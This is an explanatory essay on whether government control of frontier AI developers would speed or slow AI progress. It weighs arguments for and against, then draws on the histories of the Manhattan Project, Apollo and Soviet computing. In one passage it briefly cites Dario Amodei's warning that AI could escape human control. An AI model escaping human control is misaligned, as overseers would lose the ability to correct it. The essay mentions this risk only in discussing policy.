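# Would Government Control Speed Up or Slow Down Frontier AI?

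## What would government control mean, and who expects it to speed AI up or slow it down?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence at a given time and the work of building its successors. In the United States, private companies do that work. Buchanan and Collins write in *The AI Grand Bargain* that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI lead on almost every assessment of general capability, and they give much of the credit to a decade in which Washington let the private sector operate on its own. Chinese companies are some months behind. The leading American developers tell investors that they are on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

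Proposals for the government to take charge of frontier AI development go back at least to the months after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They became prominent again in 2026, after Anthropic judged one of its models, Claude Mythos, too powerful for immediate public release. Most of the argument is about power, money and safety, but much of it also depends on whether government control would bring more capable AI sooner or later. People who think of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American program that built the atomic bomb, tend to say sooner, while those who think of how federal agencies buy software tend to say later.

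### What progress depends on

Compute, one of the five inputs to a frontier model, is the computing power developers use to train, test and run it. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Compute also requires a lot of heavy equipment. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the Substack writer jhallard counts three or four organizations able to produce state-of-the-art models and compares them to traditional heavy industry because they control land, buildings, grid capacity and gas turbines as well as computers.

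Algorithms are the methods that turn compute into capability, and a better method gets the same result with less compute. Companies guard their best methods, so one team can spend months on a problem that a rival has already solved. Staff are the researchers and engineers who find those methods, and data are the text, code and practice tasks that models learn from. Money pays for the other inputs, and the companies need it continuously. Schneier and Sanders (2026) point out in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that a frontier model loses its value within months, when a newer one appears, leaving little time to earn back its training cost.

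A government can control some of these inputs more easily than others. It can appropriate money, and in an emergency it can direct chips and electricity to one customer. But researchers can resign, and short of conscription, the government has no simple way to make them stay.

### Forms of control, from lightest to heaviest

Government control here means any arrangement in which the state decides what frontier developers build, when, and with what resources, whether or not it owns them. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) lists thirteen sets of policy levers that would give Washington some of that power. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) presents similar measures as an escalation. In its sequence, the state first learns what the companies are doing, then sets conditions on training and release, then draws the companies into defense work,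 and takes them over only after a failure or a crisis. The table sorts the possible arrangements into five forms.

| Form | What the state does | What the companies keep | Example or precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and testing | Buys models and services; examines new models before release | Nearly all decisions about what to build | Voluntary model testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
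| Legal orders | Demands reports, licenses large training runs, restricts a release, puts its own orders first in a supplier's queue | Ownership and daily research | The 2023 executive order that made developers share safety-test results |
| Soft nationalization | Combines contracts, security rules, legal orders and sometimes board seats until officials steer the companies' plans | Ownership, and separate existence as rivals | Resident inspectors at nuclear plants; the War Industries Board of the First World War |
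| Single national project | Merges the developers into one state-directed program | Possibly a share in a joint venture | The Manhattan Project, by analogy |
| Ownership | Buys or seizes the developers | Whatever the state chooses to leave to managers | Conrail in 1976; General Motors in 2009 |

The 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prioritize orders, allocate materials and finance production for national defense. Contracts and testing barely count as control, but the table includes them because stronger forms usually develop from them.

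Ownership is conventionally listed last among the forms of government control, but the size of a state's stake in a company doesn't determine how much the state decides. Mark Dalton, in the R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* (2026), discusses two current proposals: OpenAI's offer of a 5 percent stake to the US government, and Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a 50 percent stake in the top AI companies. A passive 5 percent stake would probably not change a company's research schedule. A contractor that can't do without its one government customer might have much less freedom, even if all its shares were privately owned.

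The number of decisions that need an official's approval and whether rival developers merge both affect speed more than who owns the companies. Each approval can add procedural delay, which can begin under the lighter forms of control. Only a merger fully pools the developers' compute, staff, data and methods, and that requires either a single project or state ownership in which the state combines the companies it has bought. A government that stopped halfway could therefore cause much of the delay but gain little speed, apart from any gains from the extra money and priority it provided.

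### Faster or slower than what?

Whether government control would speed AI up or slow it down depends on how fast private companies would have moved over the same period, which is harder to estimate than today's pace. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), Niall Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes the contest among these companies as essentially unregulated and finds that its only constraints are financial and physical. Both kinds of constraint can tighten or loosen without a government takeover.

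Whether government control would count as speeding AI up also depends on what the companies intend to do without it. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses commitments that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers made in September 2026 as part of a proposed slowdown. Reason's *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (2026) states its objection in its title. If the companies did hold back, a state program that kept up the pace of early 2026 would count as an acceleration.

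A financial bust would also make government control more likely to count as a speedup, because private companies would be slower. Schneier and Sanders want the government to step in if investors abandon OpenAI and Anthropic. A public laboratory with a modest budget could be slower than Anthropic in 2026 and still be much faster than a bankrupt company.

The speed of development also needs to be measured separately from the speed of release. The state can hold a finished model back from the public, as US officials did for a time in 2026 with Anthropic's Fable 5, while the developer keeps training the next one. The lead, meaning how many months a developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival, is separate from both. A takeover could bring AGI sooner and still shrink the American lead if fear of it led China to move faster.

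### The case for expecting a sprint

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known forecast of a state-led push. In *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, the leading labs "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site, and the project builds a trillion-dollar computing cluster in record time. In his view, the project could be a joint venture among the labs, cloud companies and the government instead of a formal nationalization, with a relationship to the Pentagon like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

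He calls this a prediction about what Washington will do, more than a recommendation. His reasons mostly concern security and safety rather than speed. He thinks that startups cannot keep Chinese spies out, that no chief executive should have sole command of a decisive weapon, and that competing companies will not slow down together when safety requires it. He argues only briefly that government control would speed up AI, saying the state would gather the best scientists and every available chip, and build fast. He does not estimate how much time this would save over the companies' own plans. Some of the security measures he wants would also slow development, including extreme vetting, constant monitoring and working inside rooms built for classified material.

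Aschenbrenner also admits that the government will be "incredibly late and hamfisted". He cites the early atomic bomb effort, when the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money. Leo Szilard, who had pressed for the work from the start, believed that official sluggishness delayed it by at least a year. If a government takeover of AI followed that pattern, it might slow AI down first and speed it up afterward. If AGI is only a year or two away, the speedup might come too late to matter.

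The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress on relations with China, urged what Aschenbrenner had predicted. Its *2024 Executive Summary* went to Congress on November 19, 2024. The first of the Commission's 32 recommendations, MeriTalk reported, was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people across all cognitive domains and can outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. Axios (2025) placed the proposal in the context of a broad bipartisan desire to outcompete China and little interest in Washington in regulating AI.

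The comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests more central control than the Commission clearly asked for. Its members stressed partnership with private companies and gave no specific plan for the investment. They wanted a crash program, meaning exceptional money, priority and freedom from normal rules for one technical goal. A government can run such a program without merging companies. The Alexander Hamilton Society's journal explicitly describes this version, using as its model the mobilization of 1940, when President Roosevelt turned to private manufacturers for weapons and left their factories in private hands.

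### The case for expecting a slowdown

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thinks a government takeover would lose the AI race. He made the case in "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", a column for The Free Press on March 15, 2026. According to TBPN Digest's summary, *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), he argues that the atomic bomb was built under top-down control, but private firms built the strongest AI models, even in China, where the state is far more dominant. He also says that leading researchers earn tens of millions of dollars, which no government pay scale allows, and that governments have a poor record of scaling up advanced software. In his view, putting AI through bureaucratic procurement would ruin the companies now making the progress.

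Cowen's best evidence is the comparison with China, which could seize its AI companies but has mostly chosen to leave them private. The Cairo Review's explanation is that Beijing already steers its developers through procurement, registration rules and the allocation of compute, and that a nationalized laboratory could fall behind, even with privileged access to state computers, if it lost its best people and began answering to bureaucrats. This is evidence that private firms do well, but nobody has yet tried merging several frontier developers with state funding, so Cowen is extrapolating just as Aschenbrenner is.

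Cowen wants the government as a customer. His Marginal Revolution post *The AI arms race* (2026) quotes the column's closing lines, which call for some accelerationism, some capitalism and "a prudent technocratic approach to military procurement". But he has for years distrusted political involvement in the pace of AI development. In *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves* (2023), he warned that even a voluntary pause would draw in Congress and regulators, who might then extend it indefinitely.

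Unlike Cowen, who focuses on talent, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, focuses on competition. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he treats a market as a way of finding out which ideas work, in which many firms try different things and most of them fail. If the government took charge, he argues, officials would have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. Reviews, licenses and compliance rules would follow, and companies would learn to seek officials' favor instead of trying to outdo each other. He cites the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American airline routes and fares. President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to help fix the agency, but Kahn decided that its attachment to the existing airlines could not be fixed and helped to abolish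 it.

Thierer applies the argument to both "hard" nationalization (outright ownership) and "soft" nationalization (equity stakes and profit-sharing). (Cheng and Katzke use "soft nationalization" for control without ownership, as in the table above.) His evidence fits the slow, settled regulation of airlines and broadcasting better than a rushed wartime program, and a minority stake does not by itself create a licensing office. He does have one recent case of a stake turning into control, in which the Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, reaches the same conclusion about speed in stronger language, which is unsurprising because its industry stands to lose its independence.

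### Unclear, or the wrong question

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought take no position on whether a single project would speed up or slow down AI development. They say combining all Western compute would speed it up, and the research group Epoch AI has since estimated how large a training run a national project could mount. But a single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer independent teams might produce fewer new ideas. China might also try to slow the project, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made.

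Hadshar and Davidson then ask whether centralization would lengthen or shorten the American lead, which is uncertain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States is six months ahead. A merger brings American AGI forward by four months, and China responds with its own merger, which brings Chinese AGI forward by five. AGI now arrives sooner in both countries, and the American lead has shrunk to five months. Hadshar and Davidson think a Chinese speed-up is likely enough that they don't expect centralization to improve America's chances of finishing first by much. They present this as a rough research note and attach no probabilities to it, so it is useful as a list of quantities that somebody would have to estimate.

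Cheng and Katzke doubt that the merger will happen. Several companies with frontier laboratories are worth more than a trillion dollars each, and the laboratories are closely tied to the rest of the business, so separating them would start a legal and political fight. American policymakers also tend to believe that competition put the country ahead. Because lighter measures can meet most national security needs, Cheng and Katzke expect Washington to add controls one at a time as its worries grow and to keep total nationalization as a last resort. Two years later, The Cairo Review judged that the United States was on that path and not close to formal nationalization.

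If they are right, much of the disagreement between Aschenbrenner and Cowen is about something that won't happen. Without a merger, the labs would not fully pool their resources, and their researchers would not move en masse onto the federal payroll. The narrower question is then how much delay each clearance, report or license adds, and how much time the state saves by helping with power, chips or money. The thesis's weak point is that it relies on financial, legal and political obstacles. A government that came to see AI as Aschenbrenner does, as closer to a nuclear weapon than to the internet, might overcome all three.

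### Speed is one opinion, safety another

People who agree on how government control would affect the pace of AI can still disagree about whether they want it. Schneier and Sanders would probably agree with Thierer that public ownership would slow growth in the scale of AI models. Thierer thinks this would hurt the country, but Schneier and Sanders propose it deliberately. Their public laboratories would ration training runs by public benefit, drop the pursuit of AGI, and pay civil-service salaries, and anyone dissatisfied would be free to leave. Those departures could resemble the exodus that Cowen fears.

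People also disagree about whether acceleration would be good. Aschenbrenner welcomes a bigger lead partly because the country could use some of it to work on safety. Hadshar and Davidson accept that a larger lead would weaken the incentive to race, but they add that a project created to beat China might be politically harder to pause when pausing mattered most. On that view, acceleration could leave everyone with less time without making development more cautious.

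Some people who worry about AI safety also doubt that slowing down is a good idea. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* argues that the idea deserves much more attention than safety researchers have given it. It also relays the standard objection from the writer Scott Alexander, that the slowdown would fall mainly on the United States and less careful developers elsewhere would reach advanced AI first. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds a version of this view. He warns that AI could escape human control but also says that America cannot stop while China continues. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts Amodei's point about China but asks which capabilities America is supposed to lead in, how long the lead has to last, and how a marginal advantage in models turns into military domination.

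Government control would improve safety only if it increased the safety margin, meaning how much safety work is finished by the time AI reaches a given level of capability. Slowing AI down would not necessarily do that. A takeover that delayed both AGI and safety research by a year would leave the margin about the same.

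## How did the Manhattan Project and Apollo go so fast?

President Roosevelt gave tentative approval for an atomic bomb in January 1942, and the Army tested one in July 1945, three and a half years later. Apollo took just over eight years, from President Kennedy's call for a Moon landing in May 1961 to the landing in July 1969. Both programs had enormous budgets, but they also saved time because managers paid for several solutions to the same problem at once and started building before engineers had finished designing.

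The bomb took about six years, rather than three and a half, if we count from 1939, when Roosevelt appointed a committee on uranium. For two years, the committee gave out small research contracts while officials argued over whether fission had any military use.

### Cost, staff and time

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | January 1942 (tentative), December 1942 (final) | May 1961 |
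| Result | July 1945 | July 1969 |
| Total cost | $2.2 billion ($22 billion in 2008 dollars) | $19.4 billion ($98 billion in 2008 dollars) |
| Peak share of federal spending | 1% | 2.2% |
| Peak share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% (all of NASA: 0.8%) |
| Peak workforce | Nearly 130,000 | About 400,000, mostly contractors' employees |

The costs and most of the budget shares come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). Other estimates of Apollo's peak spending as a share of GDP differ by a factor of two. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) puts the peak at about 0.4 percent for both programs, while *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, Epoch AI, 2025) gives 0.8 percent for NASA at the height of Apollo.

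In fiscal 1966, the peak year, Apollo cost $3.0 billion, or 0.4 percent of an economy of about $750 billion. Federal budget tables show that NASA as a whole spent about $5.9 billion that year, or 0.8 percent, because it had other programs besides Apollo. The Congressional Research Service gives NASA only $4.5 billion, which seems to leave out construction and administration. The 0.4 percent figure is the better comparison for a single AI program. Berg and Ho estimate that this share of the economy was about $122 billion a year in 2025, and private spending on AI has since passed that amount.

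The Congressional Research Service also dates the bomb's peak spending to 1946, after the war had ended, which is probably a mistake. A program can take 1 percent of federal spending and 0.4 percent of GDP only if federal spending is about 40 percent of GDP. Federal spending was at that level in 1945, but by 1946 it had fallen to about a quarter of GDP.

### First call on materials

In 1942 the War Production Board ran the economy through priority ratings, which obliged suppliers to fill higher-rated orders first, so a presidential decision alone did not get a project steel or copper. That July the bomb project received a rating of AA-3, the same as ordinary war construction. According to the official history by the Manhattan District (1947), the Army organization that ran the project, the military chiefs reserved higher ratings for programs such as landing craft, aircraft and synthetic rubber.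 The ordinary rating had the advantage of hiding the project's importance.

On September 17 the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had been building the Pentagon, in charge. Within two days he had moved to acquire the Tennessee site and secured a better priority rating, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. A history from Y-12, one of the plants he later built there, says his deputy went to buy 1,200 tons of uranium ore on the 18th. The next day Groves brought the head of the War Production Board a letter he had written himself, which needed only a signature to grant the top rating, AAA. According to Sciencemadness' *Groves takes command*, the official refused until Groves threatened to tell the president that the project would have to be canceled.

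A week later the project had formal authority to put an AAA rating on any item it could not otherwise get in time. The board normally wanted a detailed justification for each use of AAA. Secrecy ruled that out, so a single liaison officer in Washington approved the ratings and reported them within 24 hours. No other program had this arrangement. Early in 1943 the project needed $5 million of equipment from General Electric, but 80 percent of the company's orders already carried an AA-1 rating. An AA-3 order would have waited behind all of them, so the officer raised the order to AAA.

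By March 1946 the project had used AAA ratings on a little over $77 million of goods, about 3.5 percent of its total cost. Groves's staff evidently saved the rating for bottlenecks. James Conant, the Harvard president who helped direct the research, said in a 1965 interview for the Nuclear Museum's collection that getting the AAA rating was one of the project's turning points. The Manhattan District's history goes further, saying the project would have failed without its priority. Both accounts come from people who ran the program, but the General Electric order suggests they were not exaggerating much.

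Priority ratings could not solve the copper shortage, so the project borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind its electromagnets. When Los Alamos, the bomb-design laboratory in New Mexico, wanted seventy machine tools, manufacturers quoted delivery times of four to six months. The liaison office found the tools at a Long Island aircraft plant that was losing its contracts, posted an officer inside to keep others from taking them, and had Army trucks waiting. Much of the project's speed came from redistributing resources in this way, which made other programs wait. The Defense Production Act gives presidents a similar power today.

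### Five routes at once

A bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium, or plutonium, which has to be made in a reactor. By May 1942 American scientists had three ways to separate uranium-235 (centrifuges, gaseous diffusion and electromagnets) and two reactor designs (one using graphite, the other heavy water). Nobody knew which would work at full scale. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the wartime agency led by the engineer Vannevar Bush, paid for all five. Its scientists then proposed pilot plants for all five before they had proved any.

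Suppose there are five methods, each takes a year to test, and only the fourth works. Testing them one at a time takes four years, while testing all five at once takes one year and adds the cost of only one more test. If the first method had worked, the money spent testing the other four would have been wasted, but in 1942 the government cared far more about saving time than money.

By the spring of 1943 the scientists had given up on centrifuges, and they soon dropped heavy water too. The Army later added liquid thermal diffusion, a separation method the Navy had worked on (Office of the Chief of Military History, 1985). The separation methods ended up complementing each other, since the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb had gone through more than one of them.

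Groves also built factories while the research was unfinished. In December 1942 a team in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction, but their reactor would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. Roosevelt gave final approval that same month. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, crews began building a vast gaseous-diffusion plant before anyone had made a working version of the porous metal barrier the process needed. According to OSTI's *The Manhattan Project*, Groves believed the war left no alternative to building this early, even if it cut short the usual scientific caution.

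The first estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million, and the final bill was fifteen times that. Few governments could explain such an overrun to a legislature in peacetime, but Groves did not have to because the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department something close to a blank check for a project they knew almost nothing about.

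### Contractors and one manager

OSRD kept control of the science until May 1943, when it handed its contracts to the Army. By then it had spent $19 million on fission, less than 1 percent of the project's eventual cost. Groves turned the research groups into what one historian calls "an engineering and production effort" and hired industrial companies to run the sites. DuPont, for example, built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State. The companies already had engineers and purchasing departments that knew how to build a chemical plant, so the Army did not have to create its own.

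The Army supplied land, roads, power, water and guards. In CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, Major General Jake Kwon and Benjamin Jensen credit it with building whole cities at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos in under two years. Groves reported to a small Military Policy Committee, which Bush chaired and which his *Present Status and Future Program* traces to a conference on September 23, 1942. A dispute between a scientist, a contractor and a supplier could therefore go to Groves, and an appeal against his decision could go only to the committee.

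The Manhattan Project combined heavy government control with very little delay from approvals, procurement rules and appeals. People who cite it as proof that the state can move fast are relying on both conditions.

### Apollo's two shortcuts

Kennedy set the goal and the deadline before NASA knew how to reach the Moon. One option was a single giant rocket that would land an entire spacecraft and bring it back, but nobody had built a rocket that large. Another was to launch the parts separately and join them in Earth orbit. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley center, argued for lunar-orbit rendezvous, in which a mother ship circles the Moon while a light lander takes two astronauts down and brings them back up to meet it. The heat shield and the fuel for the trip home stay in lunar orbit, so a single Saturn V rocket could launch the whole mission.

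NASA chose Houbolt's method in July 1962, fourteen months after Kennedy's speech. It was risky because two craft would have to meet near the Moon, and American astronauts had not yet tried a rendezvous even in Earth orbit. But it divided the spacecraft into parts that different companies could build at the same time. North American Aviation built the command module and Grumman built the lander.

The other shortcut was in testing. Rocket engineers usually flew a new first stage with dummy stages on top, then added the real ones over later flights. In 1963 two NASA engineers told George Mueller, the new head of human spaceflight, that the first landing attempt would probably come in late 1971. Mueller decided that the Saturn V would fly with every stage live from its first launch, an approach called all-up testing. If the rocket blew up, NASA would lose everything on board and might not learn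 which part had failed.

The Saturn V's first flight, in November 1967, went well. On the second, in April 1968, the rocket shook badly and two of its engines shut down. NASA put three astronauts on the third flight and sent them around the Moon in December 1968. The sixth flight landed two men on the Moon, about two years earlier than NASA had forecast in 1963. That gap roughly indicates how much time all-up testing saved, although NASA made other changes in those years.

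Apollo's managers had a budget that peaked at 2.2 percent of federal spending, a deadline that every contractor understood, and a willingness to accept risks that a slower program would have removed through testing. The Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts on the ground in January 1967, showed how serious those risks were. Unlike Groves, Apollo's managers did not have secrecy or the power to take other people's machine tools.

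### When a crash program works

More money speeds up a project only if there is useful work to spend it on. Levin and Maas say this depends on a problem's "surface area", the extent to which it can be divided into parts that people can work on at the same time. A problem with a small surface area may need a series of ideas, each depending on the last, and hiring a thousand more scientists does little to speed up the next idea. Once the theory is settled, researchers can divide the remaining work into smaller problems and give each one to a different team. Levin and Maas call this final stage the "runway". By spending heavily at this stage, a government can finish a decade or more of work in a few years.

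If the United States had started a bomb program in 1932, it could have spent 0.4 percent of GDP on it, or even 40 percent, and would probably still have had no bomb by 1935. Physicists did not discover fission until the end of 1938. In 1932 nobody could have told a manager to work on enrichment or explosive lenses, because nobody knew that a bomb would need them. By 1942, physicists could list most of the work required.

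The Manhattan Project's leaders could not plan everything in advance. In 1944 the Los Alamos scientists learned that the simple gun design they had planned for plutonium would not work, and they had to reorganize the laboratory around implosion, a much harder method. So a crash program needs only enough of a plan to give most people useful work while a few deal with the surprises.

Levin and Maas's example of a sprint that began too soon is the Strategic Computing Initiative, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran from 1983 to 1993. DARPA spent about $100 million a year on machine intelligence, with goals that included a self-driving land vehicle and a computerized assistant for fighter pilots. In Levin and Maas's view, it was pursuing what people now call AGI, with only a primitive idea of what that would take. The initiative may have started too early, but it is weaker evidence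 than it looks because it was never a crash program like the Manhattan Project. The American economy was worth about $3.6 trillion in 1983, so a program that took the same share of it as the Manhattan Project did would have cost some $14 billion a year, more than a hundred times what DARPA spent.

Surface area can also change with the kind of work. Gross and Sampat contrast the bomb with radar. The main wartime radar laboratory, at MIT, worked mostly in sequence. Radar's basic science was further along, and engineers learned from each version how to improve the next. When someone suggested splitting the laboratory among several universities, OSRD's research committee decided this would make it less efficient. Frontier AI seems to involve both patterns. Researchers can run many experiments side by side, but they have to train one model before they know what to fix in the next.

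Levin and Maas thought in 2020 that AGI had probably not reached the runway, partly because no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although big technology companies could easily have afforded it. Laboratories now secure that much, so by that test AGI probably has reached the runway. Kwon and Jensen, who want the Army to help build data centers, also assume that AI now advances by refining known methods. If they are right, a government could speed up progress by spending more, but private companies are already doing this.

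### What two successes can prove

People cite the Manhattan Project and Apollo because they worked, but estimating how often crash programs succeed requires counting the failures too. Levin and Maas name five large scientific projects as precedents, all of which reached their goals, and see no reason to expect AGI to be different. They mention the Strategic Computing Initiative, which did not reach its goals, only in a footnote.

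The Congressional Research Service compares the two programs with federal energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Between 1975 and 1980 that research cost about $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars, the same as Apollo's annual average, but most observers consider it less successful. Its managers had to pursue cheap energy, clean energy and a variety of energy sources, goals that sometimes conflicted, and they needed private buyers to want the results. Groves had one goal and one customer, the government, which was not choosing on price. The best-known energy venture, the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, closed in 1986 after oil prices fell.

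OSRD's record is a better sample than the bomb alone, because the agency awarded more than 2,500 contracts, for work ranging from rockets to malaria drugs, under the same wartime conditions. The results were mixed. Radar and the mass production of natural penicillin were major successes. Scientists had promised synthetic penicillin within months, but the effort failed during the war, and the prospect of a synthetic version may have made companies slower to build plants for the natural kind. A search through more than 14,000 compounds helped produce the malaria drug chloroquine, but it came too late for the war, and soldiers instead took atabrine, which German chemists had developed years before.

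Bush backed the bomb over advanced rocketry because he thought it was more likely to be ready before the war ended. Some of the Manhattan Project's speed therefore reflects a good choice of target, and a government that chose worse targets would get less from the same methods.

Other countries' wartime efforts show that a bomb needed vast resources, but not how reliably vast resources produce one, because none of those countries tried a program on Groves's scale. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project 2010* calls the American program the only one that succeeded during the war. Germany occupied France in 1940, and Britain could not spare the resources. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), in June 1942 German officials and physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years, and Hitler decided against rushing to build one. The United States took about that long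 with far more money.

More important for AI, no private company was trying to build a bomb or land on the Moon. Without the government, neither project would have had a customer, and there would have been hardly any progress. The two programs show how much a government can speed up work that no one else is doing, but they provide little evidence about whether it can go faster than several rich companies that are already racing each other.

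*America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat 2020) used data on all the inventions OSRD funded and found that its wartime spending created clusters of technology firms and jobs around the country that lasted until at least the 1970s. The spending also shifted American innovation toward the fields OSRD had supported. This is good evidence that a short burst of public money can have long effects, but the study covers where and in what fields people invented things, not how much sooner radar or the bomb arrived. Bush warned in 1945 against carrying wartime methods over into peacetime.

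Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objects more generally to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. She thinks this analogy has displaced dozens of others and is now misdirecting policy, and she lists the Manhattan Project framing among its underexamined parts. She finds the analogy useful as a warning against leaving enormous decisions to one person, whether a president or a chief executive. But the military keeps control of a bomb, while a company releases an AI model to the public, and the harm comes later from people who misuse it. Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with such threats, and a program dedicated to racing would give it less.

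Her point about release also matters for speed. Groves needed a bomb that exploded, and NASA needed to land two men on the Moon and bring them home. AGI has no equally clear test of success, and companies keep improving their models after customers start using them. A secret project could save the effort of serving customers, but it would lose the revenue and what companies learn from customers' use.

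The historian Adam Tooze argues in *Against historic normalization* (2026) that private greed and risky borrowing drive the AI race, which makes it unlike anything at Los Alamos. He repeats a colleague's remark that canceling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Roosevelt could start, stop or redirect the bomb program without asking investors, whereas a president who took over AI in 2026 would be interrupting a boom that many people's savings depend on.

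## Why did the Soviet state build the bomb quickly but fall behind in computing?

The Soviet state owned both its bomb laboratories and its computer factories, so ownership alone cannot explain why it did so much better with bombs than with computers. It tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. In computing, it started about two years behind the leaders and was about seven years behind by the mid-1970s.

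### Four years to a copied bomb

Soviet physicists had a small uranium project by 1943, but Stalin made the bomb his top priority only after Hiroshima. In August 1945 he set up a Special Committee under Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, and below it a First Chief Directorate to run the laboratories and plants. According to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001), no other department could interfere with the directorate's work or even ask about it. A deputy chairman of Gosplan, the state planning agency, helped manage it and ran a special office that planned and financed the project. The directorate took over the institutes and factories it needed, and Beria supplied prisoners to build more.

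The Soviet state had to create an industry for the bomb almost from nothing. In April 1945 the uranium mines had 565 workers, and donkeys carried ore along mountain paths in the Pamirs. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, needed about 50 tons of pure uranium for his research reactor alone. The reactor started up on December 25, 1946. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, its design apparently came from an American reactor at Hanford.

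The bomb was also a copy. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and Yulii Khariton, the chief Soviet designer, admitted in 1992 that his team had reproduced it. Shamberg reports estimates that using the American design saved about a year. If so, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by about 1950 without the design, which mattered less than Beria's power to commandeer people and factories.

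Even so, the project ran late. A decree of June 1946 demanded experimental bombs by September 1947, and a later one moved the deadline to March 1949. The project fell behind despite the scientists' fear of punishment. Veterans of the project said Beria kept a list of leading scientists to be executed if the test failed.

### A good start in computing

Sergei Lebedev's team in Kiev began work on a computer called the MESM in 1948 and had it running in 1951, two years after Britain's EDSAC. It was the first computer in continental Europe that stored its program electronically. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, considers the MESM close to the state of the art. In 1953 the Soviet Union became the third country to put a computer into serial production.

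The gap widened over the next decade. Both superpowers first used computers for scientific calculation, but American companies then found a huge market in business records. IBM built more than 14,000 of its transistorized 1400-series machines between 1960 and 1963. The most important Soviet model, the M-20, ran on vacuum tubes. Its transistorized version appeared in late 1964, six years after the first large commercial transistor computer in the United States, and Soviet plants made perhaps 3,000 of the two models combined in 15 years. Goodman argues that leaving the gap open must have been a deliberate choice, because the Soviet military knew what its American counterpart was doing and could have had better machines sooner if it had pressed for them.

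The best Soviet computer of the 1960s was the BESM-6, from the Moscow institute that Lebedev now headed. Until 1973 its processor was at least ten times as powerful as that of any other Soviet computer in serial production. It was about as fast as the American CDC 3600 but much less powerful than the CDC 6600, which came out before the BESM-6. Its slow memory and its unreliable storage devices and printers held it back further. Soviet plants built just over 150 BESM-6s in 12 years.

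By the late 1960s, the Soviet Union had too many kinds of computer. *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* (Russian Virtual Computer Museum), by Viktor Przhiyalkovsky, later a chief designer, counts 26 institutes and design bureaus at work at the time. They had no common standards. A byte, the basic unit of stored text, was six bits long on the BESM-6 and seven on the Minsk-32. Customers had to write most of their own programs and repair their own machines, and they altered the hardware so much that two owners of the same model often could not share software.

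In 1967 the Soviet Union had 1,470 computers in use and the United States had more than 40,000, according to party archives examined in *On the Fate of Computing Equipment Production and Automated Control Systems Creation* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2024). The president of the Academy of Sciences told the Soviet leadership that American computer production was 22 times as large as Soviet production.

### The decision to copy IBM

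In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers, small to large, that could all run the same programs. Customers who outgrew one model could buy the next without rewriting their programs. The Soviet Union's attempt at such a family, the Ural-10 series, was hard to program and badly suited to keeping records, and factories probably made fewer than 1,000 machines.

In 1966 the Ministry of Radio Industry asked Lebedev's institute to plan a new family of computers called Ryad ("row"). Vladimir Levin, who later led the pilot project, recalls in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that the institute doubted both IBM's design and the idea of software compatibility. Lebedev's colleagues were busy with their own machines, which they thought they could still improve a lot. The ministry gave the work to Levin's design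 bureau instead.

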